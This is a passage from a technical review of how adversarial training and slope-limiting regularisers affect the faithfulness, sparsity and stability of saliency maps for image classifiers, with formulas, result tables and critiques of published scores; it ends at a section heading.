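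The main objection does not hold for BlockMNIST, because the experimenters know what the original networks' predictions depend on. On this dataset, the robust networks' maps explain individual predictions better, as DiffROAR also suggests for photographs. This does not confirm the DiffROAR results for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-10, where the background may be partly informative and the two kinds of network may rely on it to different degrees.

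The standard network's gradients correctly indicate that the output would change if parts of a digit appeared in the other block, and Shah and colleagues accept that this behaviour is natural. But the gradients mislead someone who wants to know which parts of this particular picture led to the prediction. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and occlusion leaked in the same way on standard networks but not on robust ones. Occlusion covers parts of the picture, so its result suggests that the uninformative block does affect the standard network's output a little, even though it rarely changes the predicted class.

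### Training with one patch missing

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, designed a test that familiarises a network with missing pixels before anyone computes a map. They divide each image into 16 patches and continue training the network for 30 epochs, with one random patch blanked out in half of the images. They then compute maps for this adjusted network and delete one patch at a time. For $N$ images $x_n$ with true classes $t_n$, the in-domain single deletion score is

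$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big\langle \mathcal{A}(x_n)_{p}\big\rangle,\; \big\langle z_{t_n}(x_n) - z_{t_n}(x_n^{p})\big\rangle\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(x_n)_p$ is the sum of the map's scores in patch $p$, $x_n^p$ is the image without that patch, and $z_{t_n}$ is the logit of the true class. The rank correlation $r$ compares the order of the 16 sums with the order of the 16 drops in the logit, and equals 1 if the two orders match.

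This design avoids several problems with the other tests. The location of the blank patch is random, so it gives no information about the class. The same network produces the map and responds to the deletions, so the score reflects what that network uses. The score depends only on the order of the falls, so doubling all logits doesn't change it.

The extra training changes the network, but apparently not by much. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.12% to 76.92%, and its probability for the true class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. The test also has a coarse resolution and ignores combinations of patches.

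On the ResNet-50, the best general-purpose attribution method, a version of Integrated Gradients, scored only 0.255, and plain gradients scored 0.127. Two networks designed to be explainable scored higher with their own attribution maps, B-cos at 0.314 and BagNet-33, which adds up evidence from small image regions, at 0.797.

Hesse and colleagues found that most attribution methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lower on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Scores fell as ResNets deepened from 18 to 152 layers, and most also fell when a ResNet-50 was made wider. Removing batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, raised the scores, and removing the constant terms as well raised almost all of them further. Maps of the logit scored higher than maps of the probability. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores.

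Some of these differences may arise because patches are easier to rank when single patches matter more. If a network can do without any one patch, the 16 drops in its logit may be small and similar, and even a good map could rank them wrongly. After the extra training, deleting the most damaging patch lowered accuracy by about 27 points for ResNet-18, 23 for ResNet-50 and 21 for ResNet-152. The loss was about 26 points for VGG-16 and 18 for ViT-B/16. In both comparisons, the networks that lost more accuracy also scored higher. This is not the whole explanation, though, because BagNet-33 lost only 13 points but had by far the highest score.

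Hesse and colleagues did not include adversarially trained networks. If their test were applied to one, the 30 epochs of ordinary training on unattacked images could remove some of its robustness, so the training would probably have to include attacks.

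## Are the explanations of robust networks more stable?

Adding noise to a picture usually changes the gradient map of an adversarially trained network less than that of a standard network. On ImageNet, however, the advantage depends on the attribution method and on how one compares the maps. One score, relative output stability, gets worse with adversarial training, possibly because the score divides the change in the map by the change in the network's output, which adversarial training reduces.

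### Measuring how much a map changes

Let $e(x)$ be the saliency map of an image $x$, and let $\mathcal{N}_x$ be a set of slightly altered copies that get the same predicted class. The maximum sensitivity of Bhatt and colleagues is the largest distance between $e(x)$ and the map of any copy. Average sensitivity uses the mean distance:

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_x|}\sum_{x' \in \mathcal{N}_x} \|e(x) - e(x')\|$$

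The maximum change in the map is hard to measure because an image has so many pixels that random sampling is unlikely to find the worst perturbation. In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) search for it with an attack that alters the map without changing the predicted class.

The local Lipschitz estimate also takes into account how much the image changed:

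$$L(x) = \max_{x' \in \mathcal{N}_x} \frac{\|e(x) - e(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

Structural similarity (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. For two maps $a$ and $b$, it compares the means $m$, variances $s^2$ and covariance $s_{ab}$ of the scores within a small window, then averages over all windows:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2m_a m_b + c_1)(2s_{ab} + c_2)}{(m_a^2 + m_b^2 + c_1)(s_a^2 + s_b^2 + c_2)}$$

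Identical maps score 1. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, but they also dominate in windows where both maps are almost blank, which brings the result close to 1. Sparse maps have many such windows, so they can score well even if their few bright pixels move.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object to measuring the map's change only against the image's change. Two nearly identical images can activate a network differently, and a good explanation should then differ too. In a small network trained on two-dimensional points, they found altered points that kept their predicted class although their internal activations resembled those of the other class. One of their alternatives is relative output stability (ROS):

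$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x' \in \mathcal{N}_x} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{e(x) - e(x')}{e(x)} \right\|_p}{\max\big(\|z(x) - z(x')\|_p,\; \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

The division in the numerator is pixel by pixel, $z$ stands for the logits, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small floor. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable map. Relative input stability has the same numerator but divides by the relative change in the image, and relative representation stability divides by the relative change in the network's internal activations.

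Agarwal and colleagues used these scores to rank attribution methods on networks that predict credit risk, bail decisions and income. For any one altered input, the logits change by the same amount whichever method produced the map, so that change cannot favour one method over another. But the logits of two networks can change by different amounts, and this difference can determine which network gets the better score.

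### A stable prediction with an unstable map

A network's prediction can stay the same while its gradient map changes completely. Imagine a network with one input pixel $x$, in which the predicted class leads the runner-up by

$$f(x) = 5 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$$

The lead stays between 4.99 and 5.01, so the prediction is very stable. But the gradient, $10\cos(1000x)$, swings between −10 and 10. Brightening the pixel from 0 to about 0.003, less than one of 255 brightness steps, reverses the sign of the map.

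What matters for the map is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. With many pixels, the Hessian $H$, the table of all second derivatives, describes the curvature. For a small change $\delta$ to the image,

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) \approx \nabla f(x) + H\delta$$

so the gradient changes by at most about $\max_i|\xi_i|$ times the length of $\delta$, where the $\xi_i$ are the eigenvalues of $H$. Wang and colleagues trained a network for CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the largest eigenvalue of an approximate Hessian. Its maps resisted attacks much better than those of a standard network, and about as well as those of an adversarially trained one. They measured the change by cosine distance, which ignores the size of the gradients, so smaller gradients alone cannot explain the improvement.

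Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, work out the bound for a network with a single layer, $f(x) = h(\langle w, x\rangle)$, where $h$ is a smooth activation function:

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \sup|h''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x' - x\|$$

For Integrated Gradients with baseline $u$, the corresponding bound is

$$\Big(\sup|h'|\,\|w\| + \tfrac12 \sup|h''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x-u\|\Big)\,\|x' - x\|$$

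The first term depends on the slope of $h$, not its curvature. It arises because Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by each pixel's distance from the baseline. The Integrated Gradients map of a linear network, which has no curvature, therefore still changes with the image, and it changes more if the network's weights are large.

These bounds do not apply directly to ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. Within a piece, the curvature is zero and the gradient map is constant, but the map jumps at the border between two pieces. A stable map therefore requires large pieces or small jumps.

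Adversarial training limits how far the loss can rise near each training image, which restrains the gradient but controls curvature only indirectly. Wang and colleagues use the fact that two gradients cannot differ by more than the sum of their lengths:

$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x')\| \le 2\max_{x'' \in B(x)} \|\nabla f(x'')\|$$

Here $B(x)$ is the neighbourhood of $x$. Training that keeps gradients small throughout the neighbourhood therefore limits the absolute change in the map, but it need not reduce the relative change. If the ripple in the one-pixel network shrinks from 0.01 to 0.001, the gradient varies between −1 and 1, so maximum sensitivity falls tenfold but the map still changes sign.

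### How the scores depend on the size of the output

As the earlier example of doubled logits showed, a change of scale can alter maximum sensitivity without changing any prediction. Multiplying all logits by ten affects the stability scores in different ways:

| Score for logit-gradient maps | Effect of multiplying all logits by ten |
|---|---|
| Maximum and average sensitivity | Ten times higher (worse) |
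| Local Lipschitz estimate | Ten times higher (worse) |
| SSIM of maps rescaled to a common range | None |
| Relative input stability | None |
| Relative output stability | Ten times lower (better) |

ROS improves because its numerator contains only relative changes, which stay the same, while its denominator, the change in the logits, grows tenfold (assuming this change is above the floor $\epsilon_{\min}$). Dividing by the change in the network's output therefore reverses the direction of the dependence on scale rather than removing it.

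The same division can make a robust network look worse. Suppose that noise changes the maps of a standard and a robust network by the same relative amount, 0.6. If the logits of the standard network change by 0.5 and those of the robust network by 0.1, then

$$\mathrm{ROS}_{\text{standard}} = \frac{0.6}{0.5} = 1.2, \qquad \mathrm{ROS}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{0.6}{0.1} = 6$$

The robust network scores five times worse, although its map did not change more than the other network's. Even if its map had changed only half as much, its score would be 3.

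Adversarial training tends to shrink the denominator. When each pixel changes by at most $\varepsilon$, a logit changes by at most about $\varepsilon$ times the $L_1$ norm of its gradient. Lunk and colleagues found that $L_\infty$ adversarial training reduces the $L_1$ norm of input gradients.

The numerator of ROS can also make a sparse map score as less stable, because it divides the change at each pixel by that pixel's own score. An increase of 0.01 is a relative change of 10 for a pixel that scored 0.001, but only 0.01 for a pixel that scored 1. A sparse map has many scores close to zero, so small fluctuations in them can dominate the result.

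### Adversarial training with and without smoothing

Bhusal and colleagues compared standard training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a smoothing block inside the network. The block blurs each feature map with a small Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. They placed the smoothing block after the first convolutional or residual block, hoping that smoother activations would make the input gradient change less abruptly.

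The architectures were a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a WideResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The $L_\infty$ budget was 0.1 for the first two datasets, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and 1/255 for ImageNette. The explanation scores for each dataset come from 1,000 test images that all three of its networks classified correctly.

Each cell of the table gives the results for standard, adversarial and smoothed adversarial training, in that order.

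| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 |
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 9.5 / 67.7 / 66.8 | 4.8 / 54.3 / 53.9 | 1.6 / 12.2 / 13.5 |
| **Plain gradients** | | | |
| Gini index (higher is sparser) | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 |
| ROS (lower is better) | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |
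| **Integrated Gradients** | | | |
| Gini index (higher is sparser) | 0.77 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.66 / 0.67 |
| ROS (lower is better) | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and worsened relative output stability (ROS) in all six comparisons. However, when Bhusal and colleagues added Gaussian noise that left the predicted class unchanged, the maps of standard networks changed the most on all three datasets. Adversarial training raised the structural similarity (SSIM) of the maps, and smoothing raised it further, especially with stronger noise. They conclude that adversarial training improves sparsity and stability under input noise, but can harm stability relative to the output.

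The robust networks were less accurate, by about 10 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 25 on ImageNette. The ImageNette network also gained little robustness, withstanding attacks on only 12.2% of images, and its sparsity barely rose. The ImageNette results are therefore weak evidence about robust networks in general.

Smoothing clearly lowered ROS only on Fashion-MNIST, where it undid about two-thirds of the increase for plain gradients. On CIFAR-10, the change for plain gradients was 0.01. When Bhusal and colleagues moved the smoothing block to the second or third residual block, ROS was slightly higher than without smoothing. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, the paper gives two values for the smoothed network, 4.36 and 4.16, and only 4.16 is better than the standard network's 4.25.

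The results also depended on the type of filter. On Fashion-MNIST, replacing the Gaussian filter with a median filter lowered ROS for plain gradients to 10.01, better than the standard network, but raised it for Integrated Gradients to 11.94, worse than adversarial training alone. People in the same study rated the smoothed networks' maps highest, but they judged single maps, not how the maps changed.

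Bhusal and colleagues also tested faithfulness with ROAD. Their score is an AOPC, the average fall in the output as the highest-scored pixels are removed, so a higher score is better.

| ROAD score (standard / adversarial / smoothed) | Plain gradients | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.32 / 0.31 / 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.42 / 0.49 / 0.49 |
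| ImageNette | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.33 / 0.40 / 0.38 |

There is no sign in the ROAD scores that adversarial training makes maps less faithful. The scores rose in three of the six comparisons, stayed level in one and fell by 0.01 in the other two. But ROAD tests the original network without retraining it, so differences in confidence between networks may explain part of the gains.

### Does the shrinking output explain the trade-off?

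A modestly smaller change in the logits would be enough to explain the worse ROS values. For plain gradients on Fashion-MNIST, ROS rose by 19%. If the maps' relative change stayed the same, a 16% smaller change in the logits would produce this rise. On CIFAR-10, a change about 9% smaller would be enough to explain the rise there.

These figures assume that the published values are plain ratios. Agarwal and colleagues plotted logarithms of their scores, and Bhusal and colleagues do not say which they used. If their values are natural logarithms, the increase on Fashion-MNIST corresponds to a factor of about 8, and the change in the logits would have to be 88% smaller. Even a reduction that large is possible, since the Jacobian penalty of Hoffman and colleagues reduced the size of the gradients thirtyfold on handwritten digits with no loss of accuracy.

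The differences between datasets fit this explanation, since ROS rose most on Fashion-MNIST, where the budget was large, and least on ImageNette, where it was tiny. For plain gradients, they also fit the other explanation, that sparser maps inflate the numerator, because the Gini index also rose most on Fashion-MNIST and least on ImageNette. They fit it less well for Integrated Gradients, where the Gini index rose most on CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues do not report the numerator and denominator separately, so their data are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

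Relative input stability would help explain the worse ROS, because it has the same numerator but a denominator that does not involve the network. If adversarial training left it unchanged, the worse ROS would be due to the smaller change in the logits. If it got worse too, the next step would be to compare the maps by cosine distance or rank correlation, which don't divide by each pixel's own score. Until someone runs these tests, the ROS results don't show that the maps of robust networks change more.

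The SSIM results need a similar check. Adversarial training made the maps sparser, and blank regions raise SSIM, so sparsity alone could push the two scores in opposite directions.

### Noise and attacks on ImageNet networks

*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) provides better evidence for stability under noise. It compared GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 with adversarially trained versions of both, using 1,735 ImageNet pictures that all four networks classified correctly. Gaussian noise was added to each picture, and the gradient maps before and after were compared using SSIM, rank correlation and the correlation of local edge directions. The robust networks' maps were more stable on all three measures.

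The average rank correlation was about 36 times higher for the robust networks. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the standard networks' average must have been below 0.03, so noise reshuffled their pixel rankings almost at random. Neither the size of the gradients nor blank regions can explain this difference, because rank correlation uses only the order of the scores.

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, found a less consistent advantage for robust networks. On four smaller datasets (digits, clothing, traffic signs and flowers), adversarial training made Integrated Gradients maps more stable under attacks designed to displace the highest-scored pixels. On ImageNet, they randomly raised or lowered the value of every pixel in a picture and counted how many of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000. They also used a more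 lenient count, which accepts a pixel if it is within three pixels, both horizontally and vertically, of one in the other set.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Exact overlap, standard / robust | Overlap within three pixels, standard / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.38 / 0.17 | 0.79 / 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 / 0.19 | 0.71 / 0.73 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 / 0.56 | 0.76 / 0.97 |

DeepLIFT assigns each input pixel a share of the difference between a network's output for an image and its output for a reference image. With DeepLIFT, the robust network's maps were much more stable, but with plain gradients they were less stable on both measures.

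The lenient count avoids penalising a map that shifts by a pixel or two, but it is hard to use for comparing networks. If two unrelated maps each had their top 1,000 pixels scattered at random over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, about 62% of those pixels would count as matches by chance. The chance level is lower when the top pixels lie close together, so the count favours a standard network, whose gradient map is scattered.

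This does not explain why the exact overlap for plain gradients was also lower for the robust network, which appears to conflict with the results of Bansal and colleagues. The two studies used different noise and different robust networks. The exact overlap also covers only the top 1,000 pixels, or 2% of the picture, while Bansal and colleagues compared whole maps. A robust network might still rank the object's pixels above the background's but change the order of the highest-ranked pixels.

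### Sensitivity to the attribution method's settings

A map can also change when the image and the network stay the same. Many attribution methods have settings that users choose by habit or leave to chance, such as the number of samples or the random seed. Bansal and colleagues varied one setting at a time on the same four networks and measured how similar the resulting maps were.

SmoothGrad uses 50 noisy copies of an image by default. With 100 to 800 copies, the robust networks' maps remained almost identical to the default ones, while those of standard networks changed more. One would expect this if a robust network's gradient barely responds to noise, because a few samples would then give a good average.

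Meaningful Perturbation searches for its blurred mask step by step. Its maps were 1.4 times as consistent for robust networks as for standard ones when the number of steps varied, as measured by SSIM, and 1.22 times as consistent when the random seed varied. On robust networks the search settled after about 10 steps, compared with the default of 300. Stopping the search early would therefore mean comparing a finished map from a robust network with an unfinished one from a standard network. Changing the blur radius made the maps more scattered for the standard ResNet but smoother and more localised for the robust one.

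Explanations of robust networks were not consistently more stable when they were produced with LIME or by sliding a patch over the image to cover part of it. Bansal and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks resistant to small changes in individual pixels but not to the loss of whole patches. Nourelahi and colleagues found a similar pattern in localisation scores, with clear gains for gradient-based methods and none for LIME.

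Bansal and colleagues also recorded how much the settings affected localisation, deletion and insertion scores. Across all settings, these scores varied 2.4 times less for robust networks. Robust networks' lower confidence may account for some of the difference in deletion and insertion, because it compresses those scores. It cannot account for the difference in localisation, where the typical variation was 51% of the mean for standard networks and 31% for robust ones.

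### Stability at the cost of faithfulness

A map that is the same for every image has a sensitivity of zero, an SSIM of 1 and an ROS of zero, but explains nothing. Stability is therefore not enough to make an explanation faithful, although *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a robust interpretation should help uncover faithful explanations. Stability is not always desirable either, because an accurate gradient map of the one-pixel network above has to be unstable.

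Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, treat the conflict as an optimisation problem. They measure unfaithfulness by the squared distance between the explanation and the true gradient, and instability by the squared distance between the explanations of similar inputs. Suppose a feature has a gradient of 1 at one input and 0 at a similar one. The best pair of scores, $e_1$ and $e_2$, then minimises

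$$(e_1 - 1)^2 + e_2^2 + \lambda(e_1 - e_2)^2$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on stability. The solution satisfies $e_1 - e_2 = 1/(1+2\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0$, the scores are the true gradients, 1 and 0. With $\lambda = 1$, they are 2/3 and 1/3, so the explanation is three times as stable, but each score is off by a third. The conflict disappears only if the gradient is the same everywhere, as in a linear function.

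SmoothGrad involves the same compromise, controlled by the amount of noise. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2025) study a different kind of stability, the similarity between the maps of two networks trained on different data. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images. Smoothing raised the SSIM between the networks' gradient maps from 0.163 to 0.227 and increased the overlap of their 500 highest-scored pixels. But adding more noise moved the smoothed maps further from the original gradients. Ye and Farnia prove an upper limit on this distance that grows in proportion to the noise.

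Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, show that a model's robustness determines how robust its explanations are, so a robust model provides stable explanations without smoothing. For other models, smoothing can make explanations more stable but less faithful, a tradeoff they prove can occur with SmoothGrad.

Smoothing can also hide differences between networks. As Bansal and colleagues averaged over more noisy copies, SmoothGrad maps of a standard ResNet grew more similar to the plain gradients of the robust ResNet, and SSIM rose by a factor of up to about 1.4. Although the networks had not changed, someone who saw only the smoothed maps could conclude that they worked more alike than they do. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) call the general problem an "explanation gap", in which methods such as Grad-CAM produce smooth maps by explaining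 a surrogate for the network rather than the network itself.

How much smoothing reduces faithfulness depends on how faithfulness is defined. Ye and Farnia measure the distance from the unsmoothed map, and Tadesse and colleagues point out that Tan and Tian's measure also reduces to matching the gradient under certain conditions. By these definitions, any departure from the gradient is an error, even where the gradient describes only a tiny fluctuation in the output. But smoothing can improve results in tests that remove pixels. In the retraining experiments of Hooker and colleagues, two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than plain gradients.

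These smoothing results are about changing the map of a fixed network, so they don't imply that the stable maps of robust networks are less faithful. For both robust and standard networks, the plain gradient map is the network's exact gradient, so it has zero error on a gradient-matching test. Robust training makes the maps more stable but the network less accurate.

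## Which regularisers improve explanation scores, and by how much?

Penalties and constraints that limit how quickly a network's output changes with its input usually make its saliency maps sparser and less sensitive to noise. Their effect on faithfulness ranges from large to negligible, depending on the architecture, the images and what the test replaces removed pixels with.

### Penalising the response to random noise

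Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, trained two architectures, PreResNet10 and VGG19, in four ways on ImageNette. They used standard training, $L_\infty$ adversarial training, the Jacobian penalty of Hoffman and colleagues, and a new penalty called NsLoss. They suspect that robust networks are more interpretable because they tolerate random noise, not because they withstand worst-case attacks. NsLoss therefore penalises the response of every neuron, including the logits, to random noise:

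1. For each image in a batch, draw five random copies at a fixed Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ from the original.
2. Record the activation of each neuron $j$ in each layer $i$, for the originals and the copies.
3. Average the absolute activation over the originals. Call this $MA_{ij}$.
4. Average the absolute difference between the activations for originals and copies. Call this $MD_{ij}$.
5. Compute the neuron's sensitivity, $NS_{ij} = MD_{ij} / (\varepsilon\,|M_i|\,MA_{ij})$, where $|M_i|$ is the number of neurons in the layer.
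6. Multiply each sensitivity by $MA_{ij}$ and add up the results.

The factor $MA_{ij}$ in the last step cancels the one in the step before, which leaves

$$\mathrm{NsLoss} = \sum_i \frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_j \frac{MD_{ij}}{\varepsilon}$$

The NsLoss penalty is the average change in activation per unit of distance, summed over the layers. Because the change is not measured relative to the neuron's usual activation, a network can lower the penalty by shrinking all its activations. Moshe and colleagues expect NsLoss to shrink the gradients near the training images. Like the Jacobian penalty, it therefore acts on something that sensitivity scores also measure.

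The noise is fairly strong, with $\varepsilon = 20$. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, it changes each value by about 0.05 on average, or 13 of 255 brightness steps. For comparison, an attack with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 has a Euclidean length of at most 12, although its direction is chosen to do the most harm.

### Four networks, two architectures

Moshe and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients maps for the whole ImageNette test set and scored them with the Quantus library. For faithfulness they used two scores. The faithfulness correlation is the criterion of Bhatt and colleagues, based on removing random sets of pixels. The faithfulness estimate comes from a 2018 paper by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. Moshe and colleagues give no formula for it, but the usual version removes one feature, or one small group of features, at a time:

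$$\mu_E = \operatorname*{corr}_{i}\big(e_i(x),\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})\big)$$

Here $e_i(x)$ is the map's score for feature $i$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the image without that feature. Both scores lie between −1 and 1. Zero means the map does not predict the effect of removing features, and a negative value means removing higher-scored features tends to matter less.

| | Standard | Adversarial | Jacobian penalty | NsLoss |
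|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PreResNet10** | | | | |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.0233 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate (lower is better) | 52.95 | 19.89 | 20.21 | 10.32 |
| Faithfulness correlation | −0.02 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Faithfulness estimate | −0.22 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Entropy (lower is sparser) | 10.19 | 9.99 | 10.02 | 9.89 |
| Gini index (higher is sparser) | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
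| Accuracy | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy under attack | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| **VGG19** | | | | |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.635 | 0.060 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate (lower is better) | 43.52 | 16.65 | 21.89 | 14.96 |
| Faithfulness correlation | −0.021 | −0.031 | 0.000 | −0.007 |
| Faithfulness estimate | −0.176 | −0.222 | −0.133 | −0.076 |
| Entropy (lower is sparser) | 10.04 | 9.82 | 9.94 | 9.63 |
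| Gini index (higher is sparser) | 0.638 | 0.694 | 0.665 | 0.744 |
| Accuracy | 0.962 | 0.941 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Accuracy under attack | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Moshe and colleagues conclude that robust networks are more interpretable than standard ones because their explanations are less sensitive, more faithful and less complex, and that NsLoss gives the most interpretable networks. Their sensitivity and complexity results support this on both architectures, but their faithfulness results support it only on PreResNet10.

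On VGG19, the adversarially trained network has the lowest faithfulness of the four on both scores. All four correlations are within 0.031 of zero, so the maps are poor predictors of what happens when pixels are removed. All four estimates are negative, and although NsLoss brings the estimate closer to zero, its map still ranks features slightly the wrong way round. In the VGG19 pictures that Moshe and colleagues show, however, the standard network's maps mostly mark the background, while those of the other three networks mark the parachute or the church. The adversarially trained network's maps are therefore more plausible than the standard network's, but no more faithful by these scores.

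Moshe and colleagues also report that the Jacobian penalty improves interpretability about as much as adversarial training. That is roughly true of the Gini index, but the faithfulness estimate on PreResNet10 is 0.15 with the penalty and 0.42 with adversarial training. On VGG19, the penalty gives the better faithfulness estimate.

The comparison on PreResNet10 is also uneven. Moshe and colleagues say that all the networks except the standard one have roughly the same accuracy, but the adversarially trained network reaches only 0.79, against 0.90 for the two regularised ones. The scores cover the whole test set, so about a fifth of the adversarially trained network's maps explain wrong answers. A second experiment allows a comparison at nearly equal accuracy. After ten epochs with a very strong NsLoss penalty ($\lambda = 1000$), PreResNet10 had an accuracy of 0.78, a faithfulness estimate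 of 0.45 and a Gini index of 0.71. The adversarially trained network's estimate was 0.42 and its Gini index 0.64, so NsLoss gives clearly sparser maps but has hardly any advantage in faithfulness. With $\lambda = 200$, the NsLoss network's estimate was 0.38 and its accuracy 0.90, so the real advantage of NsLoss is that it gets most of the same faithfulness with less loss of accuracy.

### How large are the gains?

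Moshe and colleagues report some ratios as percentages. They give a reduction in sensitivity of "over 116%" on PreResNet10, but a positive score cannot fall by more than 100%. The standard network's score is about 116 times that of the regularised networks, which is a fall of 99%. Their improvement of "over 500%" in the local Lipschitz estimate is a fivefold reduction, or 81%. For VGG19, they credit NsLoss with 317% and the Jacobian penalty with 156%, but in their table the Jacobian penalty has the larger ratio.

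Even after this correction, the hundredfold falls may exaggerate how much steadier the maps became. Moshe and colleagues do not say whether they brought the maps to a common scale before computing sensitivity. If they did not, smaller gradients alone would lower the score. Scale seems to play a part, because the two standard networks have similar accuracies and local Lipschitz estimates, but their maximum sensitivities differ by a factor of 27. On PreResNet10, the Jacobian penalty lowered maximum sensitivity by a factor of 116 but the local Lipschitz estimate by a factor of only 2.6. Both scores measure the distance between two maps and should fall by similar amounts when the maps and noise are the same, so either the scaling or the noise must have differed between the two scores.

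The changes in sparsity are easier to interpret, because a map with entropy $H$ is as concentrated as one that spreads its weight evenly over $e^H$ pixels. The standard PreResNet10's maps cover the equivalent of about 26,600 pixels and the NsLoss network's maps about 19,700, a reduction of 26%. On VGG19, NsLoss gives a reduction of 34%. Adversarial training gives reductions of 18% on PreResNet10 and 20% on VGG19, and the Jacobian penalty 16% and 9%. These changes are moderate, and even the sparsest maps cover the equivalent of 15,000 pixels.

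### A hard limit on the slope

A penalty discourages steep slopes, but a network can still have them where the loss makes them worthwhile. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, contrasts regularisation with a constraint that allows only 1-Lipschitz functions. The output of such a function never changes by more than the distance between the inputs:

$$|f(x) - f(z)| \le \|x - z\|$$

A chain of 1-Lipschitz functions is itself 1-Lipschitz, so a network is 1-Lipschitz if each of its layers is. In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) constrain each layer by keeping its weight matrix close to orthogonal, so that it preserves lengths. They replace ReLU with an activation function that sorts the values in pairs.

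They train these networks with a loss from the theory of optimal transport. For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, where $\mu$ is the distribution of images in class $+1$ and $\nu$ that of images in class $-1$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[f(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; m - y f(x))\big]$$

The first two terms push the average scores of the classes apart. Without a limit on the slope, a network could widen this gap indefinitely. With the limit, the widest possible gap equals the smallest average distance that the images of one class must move to become those of the other. The pairing of images that gives this smallest distance is called the transport plan. The third term penalises images that are on the wrong side of the decision boundary or whose score is within a margin $m$ of it. With this term added, the loss still corresponds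 to an optimal transport problem.

If a network minimises this loss exactly and the plan pairs an image $x$ from class $+1$ with an image $z$ from the other class, the score must fall at the maximum rate all the way along the line from $x$ to $z$ to keep the classes as far apart as possible. So the gradient at $x$ has length 1 and points directly away from $z$.

Now let $f(x) = 3$. Because of the limit on the slope, no change shorter than 3 can bring the score down to zero, and a step of length 3 against the gradient does exactly that. The nearest adversarial example is therefore

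$$x_\delta = x - f(x)\,\nabla f(x)$$

The gradient of an ordinary network gives only the direction in which the score changes fastest at first, and the slope may be quite different a short distance away. In the 1-Lipschitz network, the gradient gives the direction of the boundary, and the gradient and score together give its distance. Serrurier and colleagues interpret the path along the gradient as a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the image would have to change to get the other label. By following the gradient, they turned a handwritten 0 into a 5 and opened closed mouths in photographs of faces.

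The proof requires that the two classes do not overlap, that the margin is less than twice the smallest distance between them, and that training finds the exact minimum. The method did not give convincing counterfactuals on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Serrurier and colleagues suspect that it is too hard to define a transport plan for every pair of classes.

### How the constrained networks score

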